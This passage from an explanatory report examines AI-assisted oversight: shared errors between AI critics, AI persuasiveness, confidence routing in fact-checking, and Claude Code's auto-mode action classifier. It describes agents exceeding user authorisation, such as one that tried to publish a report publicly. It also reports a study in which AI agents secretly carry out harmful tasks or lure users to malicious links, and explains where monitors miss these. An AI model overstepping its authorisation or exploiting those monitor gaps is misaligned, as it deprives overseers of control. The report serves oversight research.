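An AI critic may also fail without trying to deceive, by making the same mistake as the model it checks. This would not be surprising, because most large language models learn from similar text by similar methods. Two studies from 2025 measured shared mistakes across many models.

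In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong option | If they chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Agreement was higher between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even those from different companies. The random baseline makes the overlap look somewhat worse than it is, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people choose the same ones too.

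The first column of percentages applies fairly directly to AI critics. Suppose a critic checks a wrong answer by solving the problem itself, and also gets it wrong. It won't object if it reaches the same wrong answer, but if it reaches a different one, it will at least object, though for a bad reason.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked instead whether models agree more than their accuracy would lead one to expect. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. Their measure, called CAPA, allows for this:

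$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree, taking into account the probability each assigns to every option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent ones would. For example, two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, CAPA is about 0.42.

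Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

They also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model from Alibaba, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Kim and colleagues found that a judge also marks down a model that is better than itself, because it cannot recognise a right answer to a question it gets wrong. This is likely to happen when an older model supervises a newer one.

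Agreement among AI reviewers is weak evidence that they are right. In a simulation by Baumann and colleagues, AI reviewers' scores for papers correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores.

### A judge who hears only AI arguments

An AI critic or debater that argues well could persuade a reviewer even when it is wrong. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI can be. In nearly 19,000 text conversations, AI systems and people tried to change other people's opinions, mostly on questions of UK policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time for research and could win up to £1,000. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than they did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as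 effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a misaligned AI could sway the people who audit it, but their experiments don't measure this directly. The experiments concerned opinions on policy, where there is often no right answer, and each person heard only one side. A judge in a debate also hears an equally skilled opponent. Still, a reviewer who reads a single AI critic's report is in much the same position as the people in these experiments, because the reviewer has no rival account to compare it with.

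For human judges, the finding supports Kenton's case for word limits. If a model makes five times as many claims as a reviewer has time to verify, the reviewer will leave most of them unchecked. But a limit doesn't make the AI harmless, because at human length and speed it was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

### Critics from different developers

Recent evidence suggests that using a critic from another company does little by itself to solve the problem of shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on choosing the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's own models. The correlation between leading models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07, but the open-weight models were also less accurate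 on this test.

A second opinion still has some value when the correlation is 0.42. The leading models in that test were wrong about 11% of the time. If their errors were independent, two of them would both be wrong on about 1.2% of items. With a correlation of 0.42, the figure is about 5%. The second model therefore exposes roughly half of the first one's errors, if someone correctly resolves the roughly 11% of items where the two disagree.

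Voting is a poor way to resolve disagreements between AI models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern. On 82 of the 83 items that a specialised judging model got confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Some of the answers marked correct may have been wrong, but agreement this close would be hard to overcome by adding more judges.

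Reviewers may differ more when finding faults than when choosing among fixed answers. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by a Claude model. Two reviews by that Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. Song, the study's only author, discloses gaps in the records of the same-model reviews.

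It seems more sensible to measure how much a checker's errors overlap with the judge's than to infer it from the developer's name. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors with the original judge than one from the same family. But the combinations whose errors overlapped least with the judge's gained 10 percentage points, compared with 3 for those that overlapped most. This is only a hint, because there were only six combinations. To measure the overlap, an organisation needs a set of items with known answers.

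### Tests, documents and known faults

A critic can also point to evidence that does not depend on its own judgment. If it claims that a program fails on an empty file, the reviewer can run the program on one and get the same result whether the critic is honest, persuasive or confused. The court's assistant applied the same principle by using ordinary software to match each quotation to the original document.

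*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies the idea to debate. The models work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that a weaker judge can verify, instead of trying to win. This reduces the influence of rhetoric on the judge. But if the models share a mistaken assumption, they will not disagree about it, so the judge will not hear about it.

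Tests and documents also leave out much of what overseers must judge. Running a program can show that it fails on one input, but a program that passes the test may still have other faults. Kenton and colleagues list open-ended research and difficult trade-offs between values among the tasks that have no answer key.

For such tasks, developers could at least train critics for accuracy instead of persuasiveness. CriticGPT's training partly did this, because contractors who had inserted a bug could tell whether a critique had found it. CriticGPT also succeeded on answers that were not code, which suggests that the skill partly carries over to other subjects. Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train a critic that had to convince their weak judge. The critic did learn, but slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent and too hard to change, even with good criticism.

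This approach also depends on faults that somebody knows about. A critic that learns from bugs inserted by people may be no better at finding the kinds that people would never think of. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs instead. Developers would then have a record of each fault, even one that no reviewer could have found. But the inserted faults would still have to resemble the ones that models make by accident.

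## People checking AI answers with AI help

An AI critic gives a reviewer arguments to consider. AI can also help by choosing which answers a person needs to see, or by collecting the facts the person needs to judge them. Three groups of researchers tested such help on questions with known answers, so they could count how often people accepted a wrong answer.

Earlier research gives little reason to expect that people and AI will do better together. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, although the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect either way. Teams tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and to gain when creating content. As *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026)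 summarises these results, the team usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but beat both when the people were better.

This suggests that an organisation should find the items on which people are better and ask them to judge only those. Confidence-based routing is an attempt to do that.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict became the answer key. The researchers also trained a Gemini model that checked facts in five steps.

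1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for evidence on each claim.
3. It selected the most relevant quotations.
4. It explained whether they supported each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran this AI rater 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors, which left about 33 per sentence. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. Confidence could not fall below 0.5 because there were only two possible verdicts.

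They also recruited 475 people online, without requiring any skill in fact-checking, to judge the same sentences without help from the AI rater.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| The majority of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI alone | 87.7% |
| The AI, with a majority of people deciding where its confidence was 0.62 or lower | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

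Routing sent 280 sentences to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the human majority on 71.3%, so the human majority got about 30 more right. Across all 1,918 sentences, that is the 1.6-point difference between 87.7% and 89.3%.

The measured gain may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. Other thresholds below 0.74 also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on using exactly 0.62.

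Routing also limits what people can correct. Based on the published accuracies, the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold. No person saw those sentences, so better human checkers could not have corrected them. Even in the best arrangement, which reached 91.3% accuracy, these errors were about three quarters of those that remained.

The method also saves less human work than it appears to. People judged only 15% of the sentences, but each judgment was a majority vote. At about five and a half ratings per sentence, 280 sentences need some 1,540 ratings, not far below the 1,918 needed for one person to rate every sentence once. Using one rater per sentence would save most of that work. Judging from the accuracy of individual raters in a later round, one evidence-aided rater per sentence would have brought overall accuracy to about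 89.6%.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues ran ten versions of the task to find out what people should see. Each version had about 72 people. One gave no AI help, and the others showed different parts of the AI rater's output. The table compares three versions on the 280 doubtful sentences.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall |
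|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences. Seeing the AI's verdicts raised people's accuracy by about 15 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 where it was wrong. The overall gain was small enough to be due to chance. Search results with quotations were the only form of help that clearly raised accuracy.

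A busy rater can adopt the AI's verdict as their own answer, and the AI's reasoning makes it look as if the checking has already been done. A rater who sees only quotations still has to decide what they show. The quotations may also be sound when the verdict is wrong, for example because the AI found the right page but misread it. Jain and colleagues suggest this possibility but did not check how often it happened.

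Showing people only the AI's verdict did less harm, and the drop could have been due to chance. The harm was clear when the verdict came with reasoning or a confidence score. The harm with the score is surprising, because the score was low for all of these sentences and should have made people cautious.

A warning and a bonus for accuracy did not solve the problem. The screen told people that the AI's output could be misleading. In a further test, the researchers doubled the hourly pay of anyone who reached 80% accuracy. Unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong then rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

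Every form of help made people slower at fact-checking. A fact-checker who receives a list of web pages has more to read. The court's assistant, by contrast, saved time because its recommendations cited passages in a fixed file.

### Practice reduced the benefit

In a third round of experiments, the participants had more fact-checking experience. The average accuracy of unaided individuals on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the doubtful sentences, unaided accuracy was 74.1%, and seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence together lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

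Practised raters could probably find the useful pages themselves. Deferring to the AI would also have hurt their accuracy more. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so always adopting its verdict would lower a practised rater's accuracy by nearly 14 points, compared with about 7 for a beginner. Some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out, because the averages cover whoever signed up for each round.

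Practice may also explain a good part of the two-point gain from 89.3% to 91.3%. The 89.3% came from the first round, while the 91.3% came from a round open to people who had taken part before. When practised raters judged the doubtful sentences in the third round, routing reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence. An organisation that employs the same checkers for months should expect results closer to those of the third round.

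### A wider test with a smaller gain

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu and colleagues tried routing on a broader set of 1,886 items from nine sources. The items included factual questions, long stories, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times. Each item also received at least three answers from a pool of 420 people recruited online.

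The researchers set aside one source because the AI was right on 98.3% of its test questions. They used 40% of the remaining items to choose the routing thresholds and tested the method on the other 952. The AI alone scored 68.9%, the human majority 49.9%, and the best routing method 69.3%. The routing method's 0.4-point gain over the AI alone amounts to four items, and the study was too small to distinguish it from chance.

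| Who was right | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 41.0% |
| Only the AI | 266 | 27.9% |
| Only the people | 85 | 8.9% |
| Neither | 211 | 22.2% |

A perfect routing method would send people the 85 items in the third row and score 77.8%, the highest score routing could achieve. If human and AI errors had been independent, there would have been about 148 such items, but the same items tended to be hard for both, which left routing much less to gain. Some human answers may also have repeated AI mistakes, because the "unaided" participants could use AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively.

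The method sent only nine of the 85 items to people. Since the net gain was four, it must also have gotten about five items wrong that the AI had right.

The AI's confidence was fairly high on the other 76, averaging 0.70, so it could not be used to find them. It was lowest on the items nobody got right, averaging 0.52. Low confidence therefore tended to identify questions that were hard for everyone, and sending those to people achieves nothing. Even a threshold chosen with hindsight would have reached only 69.5%.

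### When a model repeats its mistake

More runs do not help when a model keeps repeating the same mistake, as a yes-or-no question shows. Let $p$ be the chance that a model answers a particular question correctly on any one attempt. Over many attempts, the share of answers in the larger group approaches

$$\max(p,\ 1-p).$$

The agreement is 0.9 whether $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1. Running the model 5,000 times instead of 50 would measure the agreement more precisely but wouldn't show whether the majority answer was right.

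Resampling can therefore detect errors that come from guessing, because a model with no firm basis for an answer will give different ones on different attempts. But if the model brings the same false belief or misreading to every attempt, its answers will agree and resampling will miss the error. High agreement is therefore good evidence only on tasks where such errors are rare. They were fairly rare in the fact-checking study, where the AI was right on about 92% of the sentences above the threshold. Each run also searched the web afresh, which probably helped to expose claims with thin or conflicting evidence.

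Deception was much harder to detect. Xu and colleagues tested 39 measures of the AI's confidence, scoring each by how often it rated a right answer above a wrong one. Chance would give a score of 0.5. On the general benchmark, the best measure scored 0.81 and measures of agreement scored about 0.69 to 0.73, but on the deception transcripts all of them scored about 0.5. This is weaker evidence against resampling itself than it appears, because the researchers had the separate answers for only 30 of the 306 transcripts and a single overall confidence score for the rest.

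Adjusting the scores could not fix this. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy on average. The AI was right on about 77% of the deception transcripts, so if it had reported 77% confidence every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated. But with the same score on every transcript, nobody could have used the scores to decide which ones a person should read.

### Why routing worked better in one study

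The two studies differ in so many ways that a direct comparison cannot isolate one cause.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Checking single factual sentences | Questions from eight sources |
| AI | Gemini model trained for the task, with web search | GPT-5-mini, a general model |
| Confidence | Agreement among repeated runs | The model's stated confidence, adjusted for past accuracy |
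| AI's lead over the human majority | 7 points | 19 points |
| Accuracy where the AI was least confident | People 71.3%, AI 60.5% | People 35.2%, AI 37.7% |
| Gain from routing to unaided people | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

One of the eight sources, a set of factual search questions, is a better comparison. With the same general model and pool of people as the rest of Xu's study, routing raised accuracy on these questions from 86.7% to 88.3%, also a gain of 1.6 points. That is only three questions out of 180, so it could be luck, but it suggests that the task mattered more than the choice of model or raters. People beat the AI mainly on questions that a single search could settle, while the AI did better when the answer required several linked facts.

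The quality of the confidence score also mattered, as the deception transcripts show. They made up 19% of the test items but accounted for 28 of the 85 items that only people got right. In one set of transcripts, an AI agent carried out an office task and sometimes also a secret, harmful one. People detected familiar signs of fraud, such as inappropriate emails, while the AI detected wrong amounts in routine transactions. Perfect routing would have added 22 points on this set, but the actual method added nothing.

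Xu and colleagues propose sending suspected social manipulation to people and technical threats to the AI. This would make use of their different strengths, but an organisation would need to know what kind of deception it faced before anyone had detected it. Having both check every transcript would avoid this problem, but would take up the human time that routing was meant to save.

### Two suggestions or a list of smaller questions

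Xu and colleagues also tested two forms of help on items where the AI's confidence was lowest. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their average accuracy on 122 test items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

Most of the gain came from items that the AI had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this gap as over-reliance. The problem is milder than in the fact-checking study, because average accuracy did not fall where the AI was wrong. But people still adopted an AI suggestion in 61% of those cases. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence items, the majority answer was right without help but wrong after two incorrect AI suggestions.

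In the second form of help, the AI divided each item into about nine smaller questions and answered them. People answered the ones where its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total. The AI then combined all the answers into a single answer. This worked fairly well for factual questions with several steps, because a person could look up the missing fact.

On deception, the final answer was wrong on all 17 test transcripts, although the unaided human majority had been right on nine. Guessing would have got about half right, so the final answers may not have addressed the question at all. In one transcript, an AI tutor discussed gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The AI divided the task of judging this transcript into ten questions on topics such as weeds and cat deterrents, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People could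 not correct this omission by answering their share of the questions well.

### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

People in these experiments usually had little time for each item. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 British freelancers about 20 minutes of online research per question, so their study is a useful test of whether more time solves the problem. The 48 two-choice questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 had answered 75% of them correctly, and the participants knew it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

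Participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, revised their estimate, did their research without AI chatbots, and gave a final estimate. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The research questions did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, and those without them were right 74% of the time. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have been right 75% of the time. Experts thought only 39% of the research questions for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

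After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so the research had some value. But many participants treated an answer as confirmed when they found nothing to contradict it. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but confidence in wrong answers should still fall on average. Suppose that 25 of 100 answers are wrong and that research exposes ten of those. Confidence should drop to about zero for the ten exposed answers and rise to 83% for the rest, because 75 of the remaining 90 are right. Average confidence in the 25 wrong answers would then fall from 75% to 50%. In the experiment it rose, which suggests confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports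 what one already believes. With only 12 wrong answers, though, a few questions with misleading material online could have contributed.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, people saw arguments for both answers before they talked to a language model. *Confirmation bias*, the extended version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that this improved accuracy where the model was wrong. But overall these people scored 73%, no better than the model's 75%. People who only talked to the model scored 69%.

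### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

These results seem to conflict with an influential experiment from Anthropic. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. One task used exam questions on many subjects, and the other used questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit. On both tasks, people with the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone.

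The experiment was small, with five people on each task. The researchers excluded one person from each group for doing too well without help, because the design required people less capable at the task than the model.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the chatbot 4.5 messages on average, while those who answered wrongly had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. This suggests a simple strategy of answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answer on the others.

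The strategy can beat both the person and the AI without any skill at judging the AI's work. Suppose that a person knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and that the AI is right on a share $a$, whether or not the person knows the answer. The person's accuracy with the strategy is

$$k + (1-k)a,$$

which is $k(1-a)$ higher than the AI's. If the person knows 40% of the answers and the AI is right 70% of the time, the team scores 82%, a gain of 12 points. If the AI improves to 95%, the gain shrinks to 2 points. On the questions that the person doesn't know, every one of the AI's mistakes gets through in both cases.

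The reanalysis does not prove that participants used this strategy. People ask more about questions they find hard, so long conversations could accompany wrong answers even if the conversations helped. The reanalysis also does not explain the gain on the stories. Participants had no time to read the stories in full and could not have known the answers beforehand, and Recchia and colleagues found no link there between the number of messages and accuracy. At least on that task, people seem to have got useful information by questioning an unreliable model.

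## Developers approving the actions of coding agents

The people in these experiments judged answers, and a wrong judgment only lowered their score. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task on its own by editing files, running commands and testing the results. Developers who use one also have to judge its actions, some of which are irreversible. One bad command can delete a database or publish a password, and the finished code may contain no trace of that command.

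The original default settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handled this risk by requiring a developer to approve every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A developer might answer dozens or hundreds of these permission prompts in a day. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for individual and team customers to "auto mode", in which an AI classifier decides which actions may go ahead. A later release made auto mode the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

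### How auto mode checks an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design, which works roughly as follows.

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked. So do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can inspect and reverse later.
2. For most other actions, a language model makes a quick decision to allow or block, with instructions to block if in doubt.
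3. If the decision is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and may allow it after all.
4. If the action stays blocked, Claude Code instructs the agent to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the developer.

Anthropic gives the classifier the developer's messages and the agent's actions, but leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action.

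Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and misses on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick decision, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning step removes nearly all the false alarms, but it lets through about ten more of every hundred dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the developer had agreed to it. For example, a developer who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Developers should be better than the classifier at judging what they agreed to, because they know what they meant.

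### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the classifier with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic tested its classifier on the same commands.

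The testers blocked 143 of the commands and the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
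| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. Adding the testers' check to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, for a total of 943.

If the errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6. A gap this large would be unlikely to be chance if every command was a separate case, but Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. The shared errors also made little practical difference. Catching 16 would have raised the combined catch rate only to 90.5%, because testers who block one dangerous command in seven add little to a good classifier even when their errors are independent of it.

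### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run longer without interruption. The company designed the study and published the results in a product announcement, which gives much less detail than a research paper would. For example, it omits how often the testers blocked harmless commands.

The testers were also working outside their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer who might lose a week's work to a bad command. A developer's main advantage over the classifier is knowing what they asked the agent to do and why, and the testers did not have it. The experiment may therefore understate how many of the classifier's misses a developer would catch in practice.

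The danger was meant to be obvious, and each tester encountered it only once. The result is therefore a poor guide to subtler dangers, which would probably be harder for both people and the classifier to catch. On the 52 real cases, the full classifier stopped 83%, compared with 89% in the experiment.

Anthropic also looked at sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment, but a model graded the harm, and people who turned on auto mode may have differed from those who did not. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often either mode leads to harm overall.

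These weaknesses make the exact numbers doubtful. They are less likely to explain away a gap between 14% and 89%.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Early in a session, the testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

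Fatigue probably explains part of this fall, but testers who clicked through prompts fastest may also have been more likely to reach 50 of them. Fatigue cannot explain why people approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this is weak evidence of careless review because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. How people avoid the prompts is better evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of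 them.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a person who has approved the same kind of command 40 times may just be tired of being asked. A tool that learned from those approvals to stop asking would let later commands of that kind run without review.

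Knowing about the risks of coding agents does not seem to make developers much more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use these agents. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or bad practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear of more incidents. The survey gives no support to the hope that awareness will make developers more careful, though it is only weak evidence that awareness makes them less careful, because the answers are self-reported and the sample is not representative.

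The survey also suggests that care in one kind of review does not carry over to another. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, about the same as the 67% among the other developers.

### Commands and plans

Before starting a task, Claude can present a plan for the developer to approve. Developers reject 39% of these plans, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

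People may examine plans more closely because a plan gives them more to examine. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the usual permission prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the user the least information of any form of approval, while plans and side-by-side views of changed code give the most. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had been uninformative. For example, a prompt may show the name of a script that the agent wants to run but not what the script does, so studying the prompt longer wouldn't help a developer decide whether to approve it.

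In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to approve four types of risky action, including destructive commands. This fits the same explanation, though careful developers may simply be more likely both to inspect changes and to refuse risky actions.

The 39% does not show that people are good at finding dangers in plans, because a developer may also reject a plan for being too complicated or after changing their mind. Rejecting a plan is also easy, since no work has been done yet. Anthropic did not plant faults in plans as it did in prompts, so nobody can compare the two catch rates. Approving a plan also doesn't settle what the agent will do if a step fails. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, failed, and then tried to publish it on a public site. The classifier stopped it, but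 a developer who had approved a plan to upload the report would have had no warning.

### Assistance or replacement

Auto mode is AI-assisted oversight only to a small extent. The developer still sets the task, can add rules, and receives a prompt if the agent is repeatedly blocked. But for individual actions, Anthropic describes the classifier as "a substitute for a human approver". The experiment therefore shows that an AI can review actions better than inattentive people. The objection depends on a different claim, that people review actions well with AI help, which the experiment doesn't show.

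Anthropic still advises users to manually review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, rather than rely on auto mode. Its engineers also wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

This advice assumes a reviewer much better than the average tester. That could be true, because an engineer about to change a live payment system has a strong reason to read the command and may have only a few to read. But Anthropic's experiment gives no evidence of how well such an engineer reviews commands. A company that follows the advice would be wise to test its own engineers with a few harmless planted commands.

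In a more fully assisted arrangement, the AI picks out suspicious actions and a person decides. If developers took over the reasoning step in auto mode, they would see every action that the quick decision had blocked, including about 85 of every 1,000 harmless ones. Of every 100 dangerous actions, the quick decision blocks about 93, and the reasoning step upholds 83 of those blocks. To match the reasoning step, developers would have to stop about 89% of the dangerous actions they saw. In the experiment, people stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier had caught. A warning would presumably raise that figure, as the ratings from other models may have helped Qazi's physicians, but Anthropic did not test this.

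If developers saw only the actions that were still blocked after both steps, false alarms would fall to about four per 1,000 harmless actions, which is a reasonable workload. But, as with routing in the fact-checking study, no person would see the cases that the AI wrongly let through.

Another way to keep people in charge is to have them write rules before the agent starts. Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. According to Salerno and colleagues, the users' own rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. People may find it hard to foresee what an agent will try.

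### Code review as the volume doubles

Even with auto mode on, somebody is supposed to review the agent's code. Developers submit their work as pull requests, sets of proposed changes that a colleague normally checks before they become part of the program. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Those customers may have been more productive to begin with, but auto mode could well create more work for reviewers by interrupting developers less.

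*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed this process at one software company, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, an active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

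| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The reviewers were working harder than the percentages suggest. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, commenting on 21% of them meant commenting on about two thirds more than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. In terms of Naito's condition, the company stayed within its reviewers' capacity by giving many pull requests less time and some none, much as Cigna did with its claims. The difference is that software now looked at most of the pull requests that people skipped.

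The available measures of quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. If more faulty code had got through, developers would probably also have followed AI-written changes with bug fixes unusually often. They opened more fixes afterwards, but new features increased by nearly the same amount.

This is moderately good news for automated review. But He and colleagues warn that their measures can miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. They also did not measure how many faults the automated reviewers caught. Human review may have caught few serious bugs before the change, in which case losing some of it would do little visible damage. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools.

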